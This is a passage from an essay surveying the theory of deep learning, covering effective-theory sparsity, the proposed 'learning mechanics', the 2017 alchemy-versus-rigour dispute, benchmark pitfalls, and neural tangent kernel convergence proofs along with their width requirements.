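Roberts argues that physicists can learn the laws of nature for a similar reason. If every group of parts in a 100-part system could interact with its own strength, a complete theory would need about 10³⁰ numbers, and measuring them all would amount to performing every possible experiment. If the parts interact only in pairs, 4,950 numbers are enough. If they sit in a line and interact only with their neighbours, the theory needs about 100 numbers, and if the interaction is also the same everywhere, it needs only one. Roberts calls this property sparsity. A few measurements determine a sparse theory, which then predicts the results of all the other experiments.

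Roberts looks for sparsity in networks by considering the outputs that a network with random weights gives on D training examples. A general description of how these outputs vary together needs roughly 2ᴰ numbers. In the simplest infinite-width limit, the correlations between pairs are enough, and there are only about D² of them. But internal features never change in this limit, so it leaves out something essential.

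The remedy is an effective theory, which in physics means a description that keeps only the effects that matter at a chosen scale. Roberts developed one with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. They start from infinite width and add the largest correction for finite width. This correction brings in interactions among groups of four neurons and needs about D⁴ numbers.

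This correction is proportional to the number of layers L divided by the width N. If L/N is almost zero, the network behaves as if it were shallow and does not learn features. If L/N is large, chance differences in the starting weights have large effects, and signals tend to explode or die out across the layers. According to the theory, L/N should therefore be small but nonzero.

In the Imbue interview, Simon gives 100 layers and a width of 10,000 as typical of a large language model, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01. But the analysis Roberts describes is for plain layered networks. Language models also have residual connections, which carry a signal past each layer unchanged, and theorists use different limits for depth in such networks.

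Sparsity gives reason to hope for a simple theory but doesn't prove that one exists. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that learnable tasks have structure, but it doesn't imply that people can describe that structure briefly. Even Roberts's sparse description is large by human standards. For 1,000 examples, D⁴ is a trillion, which is tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still far more than the single number that remains in the physics example.

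### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give the most ambitious version of the argument. They propose a theory called learning mechanics, because mechanics is the study of how forces move objects, and training moves a network's parameters under the influence of gradients. They want the theory to meet seven conditions, or desiderata:

- fundamental: it should start from the training rule, and eventually explain any assumptions it makes along the way;
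- mathematical: it should make precise statements about quantities;
- predictive: simple, repeatable measurements should support its claims;
- comprehensive: it should cover the training process, internal representations and final weights in a single picture, but not in every detail;
- intuitive: it should favour simple insight over technical difficulty;
- useful: it should reduce trial and error in training, help people design datasets and support work on safety;
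- humble: it should state where it stops working.

A theory could in principle meet all seven conditions without proving any theorems, provided that its approximations were well tested and followed from the training rule.

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified models exactly, including deep linear networks.
2. Limits such as infinite width make networks simpler and reveal basic differences in behaviour, such as that between lazy training, in which internal features barely move, and rich training, in which they change substantially.
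3. Simple laws describe some measured quantities, including the loss of large models and the sharpness during full-batch training.
4. Researchers can work out separately what some training settings do, and so predict, for instance, how the learning rate should change with width.
5. Different networks often end up alike: two image generators with different designs, for example, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

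This evidence is uneven. Each solvable model leaves out something important. Deep linear networks cannot represent nonlinear functions, and models of lazy training do not learn features. Simon and colleagues say that no general framework yet combines the two. They also note that the apparent similarity of two networks' internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Together, the five lines of evidence show that parts of deep learning have a useful theory, but the claim that these parts will join into one theory is a forecast.

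### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this evidence comes from infinite networks. In learning mechanics, the reason to think that real networks resemble them is the Discretization Hypothesis, which draws on an analogy with simulations of flowing water. Engineers divide space into a mesh of small cells, and a finer mesh gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. According to the hypothesis, width and depth are like the fineness of the mesh, and perhaps step size, batch size and the amount of data are too. Making these finite saves computation, memory and data but typically makes the network perform worse. If this is right, it would help explain why larger models do better.

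Simon says in the Imbue interview that an earlier paper showed that the hypothesis is true for random feature models. These models train only a final linear layer on top of fixed random features, so the result does not cover feature learning, the behaviour that most needs explaining.

Simon and colleagues also say that evidence of a general benefit that only finite size can bring would falsify the hypothesis. Finite width and large steps are the two obvious candidates, but the benefits of each can be obtained without them. Networks can learn features at infinite width if their output weights start smaller, although in the theory that Roberts describes they need finite width to do so. Large steps steer training towards regions of low curvature, which sometimes improves performance on new data, but the smooth path that Cohen and colleagues derived includes a penalty on curvature that accounts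 for this effect without large steps.

Both replies are convincing within their scope, but they also show how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a defender can always look for another limit or another penalty that gives the same benefit. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. For now, it is more useful as a guide to research than as a claim that an experiment could settle.

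### Objections and replies

Critics complain that this kind of theory mostly explains what experimenters already know. Researchers had measured scaling laws and seen sharpness settle near 2/η before anyone could explain either, and simulations had shown long plateaus before Saxe and colleagues derived them. Simon and colleagues see this as normal, since Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases also came before the theories that explain them. The comparison is fair, and a calculation that reproduces a known result in detail, without constants adjusted to fit, is evidence for the theory behind it. But it does not show that theory can make an experiment unnecessary. Simon and colleagues propose a harder test, predicting the exponents of scaling laws before measuring them, which no theory yet passes in realistic settings. The best counterexample to the complaint is the set of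 rules for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. These rules came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, although engineers might have found similar ones by trial and error.

Another objection is that learning mechanics does not try to explain what a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, to biology. On this analogy, the study of a model's personality and goals would be psychology. They hope their theory will give interpretability a firmer basis, for instance by working out when a feature corresponds to a single direction in a network's internal activity. This division of labour is sensible, but the help for interpretability is still mostly a plan. The objection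 also counts against the title of their paper, because a successful learning mechanics would be a theory of training and would leave large parts of deep learning unexplained.

Others point out that able people have worked on the problem for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning itself has worked well only recently, that some of the regularities they want to explain appeared only in the large models of the last few years, and that many more researchers from other fields have joined. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The point about new regularities is the strongest, because earlier theorists could not have explained behaviour that nobody had seen. The comparison with other sciences is weaker, since it could be used to excuse almost any delay. But Simon and colleagues also list ten open problems, including the scaling exponents,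 that they expect the theory to solve within a decade, so critics can check its progress.

Some doubt that this approach, even if it succeeds, will answer questions about large language models, which are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve. Defenders reply that "local" theories of single ingredients can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. This is convincing for tasks such as choosing a learning rate, but less so for questions about how the ingredients work together, which may matter most in a language model.

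A final objection is that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI. The prediction about AI deserves little weight, because it concerns a fast-changing technology and the paper gives little evidence for it. The argument from oversight is better, but it only supports wanting a theory that people can follow and check, whether people or AI systems derive it.

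## The case for experiment before theory

A third camp concludes that experiment and engineering should come before theory. Engineers have built today's largest models with little help from either physics-like or math-like theory. Simon and colleagues, who want a physics-like theory, concede much of this, crediting a good deal of the last decade's progress to shared benchmark tasks and calling the training of large models "more alchemy than science". *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of their paper on the Alignment Forum, reports that engineers have not found such theories useful for language models, though its evidence is private conversation.

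But "experiment" can mean two different things. An engineer may try changes and keep whatever raises the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring. A scientist may instead change one thing at a time to find out why something happens. A well-known dispute in 2017 was about this difference, although people often remember it as being about proofs.

### The alchemy dispute of 2017

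In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for their work on random features. Rahimi compared machine learning with alchemy in the acceptance speech. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), a news report, he granted that alchemists had discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Machine learning systems now affected healthcare and public debate, and Rahimi wanted them to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

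In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the criticism dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods they could analyse, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing the keys were elsewhere.

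This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before use, but Rahimi had not asked for that. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory," and described a problem of teaching instead. Experts build intuition by running many experiments, but they talk about whole models instead of small building blocks, so newcomers cannot learn what the experts know. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would pass this knowledge on. He also agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work.

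Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, but did not want anyone to slow down.

Rahimi and Recht corrected one of the three examples of unstable training in their talk, which involved a change in how software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the rounding had turned Adam's setting β₂ from 0.999 into 1. At that value, the running average of squared gradients gives new gradients no weight, so it stays at zero and Adam divides by zero. Rahimi and Recht therefore reclassified the failure as a software bug. The correction illustrates the standard they had in mind, because finding the cause took investigation but no theorem.

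Many people nevertheless took the talk as a plea for theory. Synced quotes an engineering professor, Yiran Chen, who said Rahimi's point was the lack of "a clear theoretical explanation". Years later, LeCun was still mocking people "who think theory has some magical properties" and dismiss engineering as alchemy (VentureBeat, *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*). The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) pointed out at the time that LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi had not made. Rahimi and Recht were partly to blame. They had asked for simple theorems as well as experiments, and had used the phrase "rigor police". They meant an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a higher standard, but admitted that the phrase had backfired.

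In 2024, the computer scientist Zico Kolter gave a keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks.

### Nguyen's three kinds of rigour

Part of the confusion came from the word "rigour" itself. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three meanings:

- conceptual rigour: clear definitions of terms such as "intelligence" and "understanding";
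- epistemic rigour: sound methods for gaining knowledge, which should make findings reproducible, predictable and explainable;
- operational rigour: testing, monitoring and other procedures that make systems perform reliably in use.

Epistemic rigour includes both mathematical proof and controlled experiment. Rahimi and Recht asked for more of it, mainly through experiment, while LeCun defended methods supported mainly by how well they worked in practice. Math-like and physics-like theorists, by contrast, disagree about how to achieve epistemic rigour.

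Nguyen's central claim is that operational rigour in deep learning "substitutes for" prior understanding rather than growing out of it. Aeronautical engineers test aircraft whose behaviour they already understand well, whereas developers of neural networks often test systems whose failures no theory predicts. These developers can still make fast progress because they can optimise a system for the same measure they use to judge it. Medical researchers cannot work this way, since practical and ethical limits prevent them from trying thousands of variants on patients. AI researchers also create the models they study, so each generation brings new behaviour to explain.

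History gives some support to putting experiment before theory. Nguyen notes that the older symbolic systems followed explicit rules, so people could trace every step, but they performed poorly outside carefully restricted settings. Understanding these systems was not enough to make them work well. However, experiment can substitute for understanding only where developers can measure what they want. Nguyen makes an exception for preventing catastrophic harm, where good benchmark scores are not enough.

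### Why understanding has lagged

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked several researchers why the field had not made progress towards understanding deep learning. Some rejected the premise. Kyunghyun Cho pointed to vanishing gradients, the fading of the training signal as it passes back through many layers. Researchers identified the problem in the early 1990s and learned to reduce it with shortcuts such as residual connections. Preetum Nakkiran argued that practitioners' rules of thumb are a partial understanding, because people who knew nothing could not predict what adding a single parameter would do.

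Zachary Lipton's explanation is more surprising, because he denies that there was ever a golden age of theory. Earlier methods had good theories of the learning algorithm, but their success on complex problems depended on hand-designed features, for which nobody had a satisfying theory. Neural networks learn the features themselves, so the part that lacked a satisfying theory is now inside the algorithm. Lipton added that theory had not caught up even with the practice of 2014, while developers had moved on to combining pretrained models, specialised data and human feedback.

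Nakkiran also noted that nobody has defined which "deep networks" a theory should include. A theory of every possible architecture would have to cover all of computational learning, while a theory of Transformers alone would be too narrow.

Cho doubted that developers must understand a model before deploying it. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help particular patients with particular conditions. Cho acknowledged that knowing the mechanism helps doctors judge who else might benefit. This matters a good deal for language models, because developers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot list its users and tasks in advance, whereas researchers running a drug trial can list their patients.

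### What controlled experiments deliver

Experiments work best for refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The Science of DL Workshop's *Workshop description* lists influential studies that neither set a performance record nor proved a theorem. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment refuted the idea that networks generalise because they cannot fit random labels. Another study found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image, although researchers had assumed networks would be robust to them. Experimenters also found regularities that theorists had not predicted, including scaling laws.

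Even so, the random-label result counted against a whole family of theories only when combined with a mathematical argument about bounds. The experiment also ruled out explanations without supplying one.

Experimenters can also control only for the factors they think of. Rahimi and Recht describe a trap in comparing optimisers. Practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam trains them well. If someone then tries a faster optimiser on the same architectures, it may reach a lower training error but a higher test error. A careless experimenter would conclude that gradient descent has a special ability to find solutions that generalise. Rahimi and Recht's explanation is that practitioners had selected models that suit gradient descent.

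Repeating an experiment does not remove this kind of error. Nguyen distinguishes reproducing a result (getting similar numbers from a new implementation) from reproducing the inference (reaching the same conclusion under different conditions). In deep learning, different implementations of one algorithm can perform very differently, and conclusions about which method is best often change when researchers test a wider range of settings.

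### Where benchmarks mislead

Competing on benchmarks has a strong record. The preface to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls climbing leaderboards "the main way machine learning advances". *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes recent progress in AI to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Recht complained about benchmark-beating in 2017 but now takes a similar view. His *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025) names "frictionless reproducibility" as the primary driver of progress. His two positions are compatible because shared code and data help people check explanations as well as compete for higher scores.

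Yet a field can report better benchmark results for years while making little progress. In metric learning, researchers train networks to place similar items close together. WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* describes a study that reimplemented these methods and compared them under the same conditions. Methods from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well, which suggests that much of the reported improvement came from unequal comparisons.

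A high score can also measure the wrong thing. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If most test photographs show cows on grass, the classifiers can score well despite this fault. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, and small changes in the choice of tasks can reorder the methods being compared. Cho warned of a subtler problem in research on how models cope with unfamiliar data. If researchers know the test data when they choose a method, the data no longer count as unfamiliar. He wanted researchers to specify the expected change in the data, then design the method, and only then run benchmarks.

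Wilson, another interviewee, thought that fears of overfitting to academic test sets might be exaggerated, and credited benchmark results with persuading a sceptical field to take deep learning seriously. But the metric-learning case favours Rahimi and Recht's version of empiricism over chasing leaderboard scores, since it took a controlled comparison to discover what the published scores had obscured.

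### What the steam engine supports

LeCun's historical examples show that engineers need not wait for theory, but they give theorists no reason to delay, and LeCun never said they did. In 2017 he told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining about it. In his abstract for a 2019 meeting, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?*, he called empiricism a legitimate method of investigation, "albeit an inefficient one", and set the goal of finding an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the aeroplane to argue for building a theory now. Thermodynamics later explained much more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft.

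The examples are also selective. Nguyen points out that spaceflight and semiconductors grew out of physics that could already make strong predictions. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

The history of the steam engine is also a good argument for theory. Engines had pumped water out of mines for about a century when Sadi Carnot analysed an idealised engine in 1824. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. With a boiler at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 per cent. Testing more engines could never have established this limit, because the next design might have done better. Engineers also learned from the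 result that hotter steam would raise the limit. Carnot reached the result by idealising, as a physicist would, but it is guaranteed to hold for every possible engine.

In a later exchange that Synced reported, LeCun suggested that neural networks might have no simple theorems of their own, just as the equations of fluid flow have no general closed-form solution. Engineers still use those equations to design aircraft by solving them approximately on computers. His comparison is therefore a reason not to expect simple theorems, but it leaves room for approximate theory.

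### Two ways to follow up a measurement

Physics-like theorists and experimenters both start from measurement, but they do different things next. In another example from the 2017 talk, gradient descent had failed to settle at a local minimum on a small two-layer network. A colleague objected that the problem's condition number, which measures how unevenly it responds in different directions, seemed too high at 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht lowered it to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour. Experimenters typically answer an objection this way, by changing the suspect factor and running the network again. The result applies to the real network, but only at the values tried.

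A physics-like theorist would look for a calculation that also covers other values. Suppose the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl whose largest curvature is κ times its smallest. At half the largest stable learning rate, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the shallowest direction by 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 10⁵, that distance takes about 69,000 steps to halve, so training can look stuck while it is still converging. If κ is 100, it takes about 69 steps. The theorist would predict that the trouble largely disappears when κ is 100, then train the network to check. If the trouble remained, uneven curvature could not be the whole explanation.

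Nguyen would call the theorist's test confirmatory, because the prediction comes first, and observes that most deep learning research is exploratory: researchers start from something that works and see what happens when they change it. Exploration is usually the better choice for an engineer who has the resources to try every option, because the theorist's simplification may be wrong and takes time to work out. Developers of the largest models don't have those resources. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) defends the theorist's habit of starting with the simplest cases, provided that theorists aim to understand the wider subject and then move on to less simple cases.

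## Global convergence and training to completion

Research on convergence is a good test of the advice to start with simple cases and then move on. The first two doubtful assumptions on Ren's list are that training reaches a global optimum and that it runs until the loss stops falling. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck at a poor local minimum, or stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Yet large networks often reach almost zero training loss, even on random labels. A network with enough parameters must have some setting of its weights that fits the data, but this does not explain why gradient descent finds one.

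Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent converges to a global minimum of the training loss for very wide two-layer networks.

### How the proof works

Their network has m hidden neurons. Neuron r multiplies the input x by its weights w_r and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. (Researchers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The output is

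f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum over r of a_r × max(w_r·x, 0)

The weights w_r start at random values, and each a_r is randomly set to +1 or −1. In the basic version, only the w_r change during training. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on n examples.

If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

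Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, although not in the input, so its squared loss is convex and has no poor local minima.

A small training step on example j moves the weights along ∇f(x_j), in proportion to the error on that example. This changes the output on example i in proportion to

K(x_i, x_j) = ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_j)

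which is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If u_i is the current output on example i and y_i is its target, adding up the effects of all the examples gives

rate of change of u_i = the sum over j of K(x_i, x_j) × (y_j − u_j)

If the kernel stays fixed, these n equations separate into independent ones, much as the modes of a deep linear network do. Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of errors across the examples, and the error along it shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time.

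Suppose the kernel is 1 between each of two examples and itself, and 0.5 between the two. The error the examples share has eigenvalue 1.5, and the difference in their errors has eigenvalue 0.5. At time 2, 5 per cent of the shared error and 37 per cent of the difference in error remain. If the two inputs were identical, the second eigenvalue would be zero, and the network could never learn to give them different outputs. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

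In a real network the kernel changes because the slopes depend on the weights, but a large width limits this change. The factor 1/√m makes each neuron's slope about 1/√m, so a neuron that moves by about 1/√m changes the output by about 1/m. All m neurons together can change the output by about 1, although each has hardly moved. The kernel of this network depends only on which neurons are switched on for which examples, and a small movement flips only the few neurons that were already close to switching.

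The rest of the proof combines two facts:

- While the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially, so no neuron can travel further than √n × E/(√m × λ₀), where E is the size of the initial error.
- While every neuron stays within a small constant times δλ₀/n² of its start, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2. (δ is the permitted probability that the random start is a bad one.)

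If the first distance is smaller than the second, neither condition can fail before the other, so both hold for the whole of training. The first distance shrinks as m grows. Since E² is at most about n/δ, the required width is of the order

m = n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ multiplies the width by at least 16, because λ₀ cannot exceed 0.5 in this set-up, and a failure probability of 1 per cent multiplies it by another million. Even without those factors, the theorem requires over 10¹⁶ times as many neurons as a large language model has parameters. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) adds that λ₀ depends on n, which Du and colleagues had overlooked.

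The theorem shows that its width is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Du and colleagues trained networks of ordinary size on 1,000 examples, for which n⁶ is 10¹⁸. As they increased the width, training converged faster, fewer neurons switched, and the weights moved less. The mechanism in the proof therefore appears at widths far below those the proof requires.

### Smaller width requirements

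Later proofs reduced the required width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Oymak and Soltanolkotabi with a result that requires just over n² parameters for n training examples, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. For deep networks, early proofs required about n⁸ neurons in every hidden layer. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Quynh Nguyen, 2021) requires only the last hidden layer to be wide. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) reduced the number of parameters to about n. In general, no proof can go lower, because a network with fewer parameters than examples cannot fit arbitrary targets.

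| Result | Network and starting weights | Neurons required | For n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, random start | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Early deep-network proofs | Deep, random start | n⁸ in every hidden layer | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| Quynh Nguyen | Two layers, standard random start | n² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Quynh Nguyen | Deep, near-standard random start | n³ in one layer | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
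| Quynh Nguyen | Deep, specially chosen start | n in one layer | 50,000 |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, enlarged output weights | √n per layer | 224 |

These figures leave out constants and other factors, which matter most in the last row. The exact condition there multiplies n by (log n)⁸. For 50,000 examples, this factor is about 190 million, which raises the requirement from 224 neurons per layer to about 3 million. The proof also assumes smooth neurons instead of ReLUs, and starting weights that nobody would use in practice. The variance of the starting output weights is multiplied by d³n², where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁹.

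Classification needs less width than fitting exact numbers, because an output only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. Bombari and colleagues cite proofs that a width growing as a power of log n is enough for some classification problems.

### The price of staying near the start

Enlarging the output weights and increasing the width both work because they let the output change a great deal while the internal weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and showed that it comes from the scale of the model rather than from width itself.

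Even a model with one parameter can stay almost exactly linear in that parameter throughout training if its output is scaled up. Let the output be α(θ² − 1), starting at θ = 1, and let the target be 1. If α = 1, θ has to grow to 1.41, and the kernel (here the square of the output's derivative with respect to θ) doubles on the way. If α = 100, θ only has to reach 1.005, and the kernel grows by 1 per cent.

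Lazy training therefore only finds new ways to combine features that were set at random. To find out whether successful networks work like this, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while multiplying its output by factors from 1 to 10 million. They divided the loss by the square of the factor to keep the training speed comparable. Accuracy dropped substantially as the factor grew and then levelled off. They then compared widened versions of two classifiers in ordinary training and in the lazy regime:

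| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did worse than two older methods with fixed features, which scored 82.3 and 84.2 per cent. This is good evidence that lazy training does not explain the success of these classifiers. But the difference of about 30 points probably overstates how much fixing the features reduces accuracy. The lazy networks failed even to fit the training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, with some eigenvalues of the kernel so small that the errors in the corresponding directions barely shrank. They note that another group reached 77.4 per cent with a linearised network designed to avoid this problem.

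The low training accuracy also illustrates a weakness of the theorems. They guarantee that the error will eventually reach zero, but if the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, the error may still be large after a run of practical length.

### Theorems for the rich regime

Features change in the rich regime, so theorists cannot rely on a fixed kernel. The best-known alternative, mean-field theory, divides a two-layer network's output by its width m instead of √m, so each neuron has to move a substantial distance to have any effect. When m is large, theorists track the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron.

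Chizat and Bach used this approach in 2018 to prove global convergence for infinitely wide two-layer networks whose starting weights are diverse enough. Unlike the NTK theorems, theirs covers training in which neurons move and features change. But it also assumes infinitely small steps, and Du and colleagues point out that the argument was not fully rigorous for ReLU networks. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) lists infinite width and infinitely small steps among the main limitations of work on the mean-field regime.

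Other proofs show that learning features can reduce the number of training examples needed. Simon and colleagues cite several for tasks in which the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. A network that learns those directions needs fewer examples than a method with a fixed kernel. These proofs assume random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, so they don't establish the advantage for images or text.

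Researchers can drop the assumptions of infinite width and infinitely small steps if they simplify the network. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) studies networks without nonlinear neurons and proves that training converges exponentially with small but finite steps, given a condition on the starting weights that can fail when the network is narrow.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves a weaker result than global convergence, but for realistic networks. It shows that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent with ordinary learning rates comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The theorem covers many modern designs, including multi-layer Transformers that meet a width condition. The permitted learning rate depends on the network's depth and its narrowest layers,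 not on its largest width as in NTK proofs.

A stationary point need not be a good solution, since it could be a saddle point. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a certain "bad" set is a global minimum, and that this set has measure zero, so a randomly chosen point would almost never fall in it. This does not prove global convergence, because training does not end at a randomly chosen point. A saddle point also has measure zero, so the bad set could contain all the saddle points at which training might stall.

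The theorem is nevertheless closer to practice than its predecessors because, as Ren points out, developers do not usually need a global minimum. They would still need a bound on how high the loss could be at the end of training, which a theorem about stationary points does not provide.

### What early stopping leaves out

The kernel equations also show what happens if training stops before completion. The time needed to reduce the error along a direction to 1 per cent of its starting value is ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. With λ = 1 this takes a time of 4.6, and with λ = 0.01 it takes 460:

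| Training time | Error left where λ = 1 | Error left where λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1% | 95% |
| 46 | Almost none | 63% |
| 460 | Almost none | 1% |

A network stopped at time 4.6 has learned the first direction and almost nothing of the second. The stopping time therefore determines which directions the network learns. If the second, slower direction consists mostly of noise in the training labels, stopping early improves performance on new data, and users of kernel methods have long stopped early for this reason. If that direction contains a rare but real pattern, stopping early prevents the network from learning the pattern.

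This makes the equation for the whole course of training more useful than the theorem about its end. The equation predicts what a lazy network has learned at any time, whereas the convergence theorem gives a single rate, set by the slowest direction. That rate also gets worse with more data, because the eigenvalues of the kernel approach zero. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) notes this problem and therefore derives rates that depend on the complexity of the target function rather than on the smallest eigenvalue.

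### How long developers train language models

Developers of large language models do not train to completion in the classical sense. Simon and colleagues describe models trained on trillions of tokens, with data increasing in proportion to the number of parameters. Developers therefore set the length of a run in advance, as part of a computing budget, instead of waiting for the loss to level off. Simon and colleagues also treat the length of training and the size of the dataset as the same quantity, which is accurate only if the model sees each token about once. Image classifiers typically make many passes over their data.

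The scaling law given earlier implies that the loss is still falling when such a run ends, because its data term, B/D^β, is above zero for any finite number of tokens D. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the data would cut this term by 19 per cent, however long the run had been. Developers stop because further improvement costs too much, or because the same computation would lower the loss more in a larger model.

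The NTK theorems cannot describe this kind of training, whatever width they require. They prove that the training loss goes to zero, which requires at least about as many parameters as examples. Bombari and colleagues point out that with far more examples than parameters, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix is zero and the guarantee fails. A language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has about 20 predictions to fit for each parameter. Text is also partly unpredictable, so a model could reach zero loss only by memorising it.

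### The mathematicians' reply

Defenders of math-like theory can answer that single-pass training makes generalisation much easier to analyse. Each batch is new to the model, so the average loss on it just before the update equals the current test loss, apart from sampling noise. The batch gradient is likewise an unbiased estimate of the test-loss gradient. The generalisation gap therefore largely disappears, and the remaining question is how fast a stochastic method reduces the test loss.

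Stochastic optimisation theory studies this question, and its classical theorems do not assume training to completion. Suppose the loss is convex, the gradients have length at most G, and the best parameters lie at a distance R from the start. Let η be the step size. Following how the squared distance to the best parameters changes from step to step shows that, after T steps, the expected excess loss at the average of the parameters visited is at most

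R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term shrinks as training continues. The second comes from noisy gradients and shrinks with the step size. Setting η = R/(G√T) balances the two and gives a bound of RG/√T. With RG = 10, a run of one million steps ends, on average, within 0.01 of the best possible test loss, and a run four times as long within 0.005. The theorem is well suited to runs whose number of steps is fixed in advance, because the best step size depends on that number.

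But the theorem needs a convex loss, so it applies to lazy networks, whose loss is approximately convex in the weights, and not to networks that learn features. For non-convex losses, the corresponding theorems guarantee only a small gradient. Single-pass training removes the problem of generalising from training data to new data, but non-convex optimisation remains just as difficult.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

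Many networks still train on the same examples repeatedly, especially outside language modelling. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked whether the theory of fresh data could help to explain those networks too. They compared two versions of the same training run. In the "Real World" the network reuses a limited dataset, and in the "Ideal World" it receives new examples at every step. This gives a new way to split up the test error:

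test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + the difference between the two

Nakkiran and colleagues call this difference the bootstrap error. The usual split of test error into training error plus generalisation gap is unhelpful when the training error is zero, because the gap then equals the test error.

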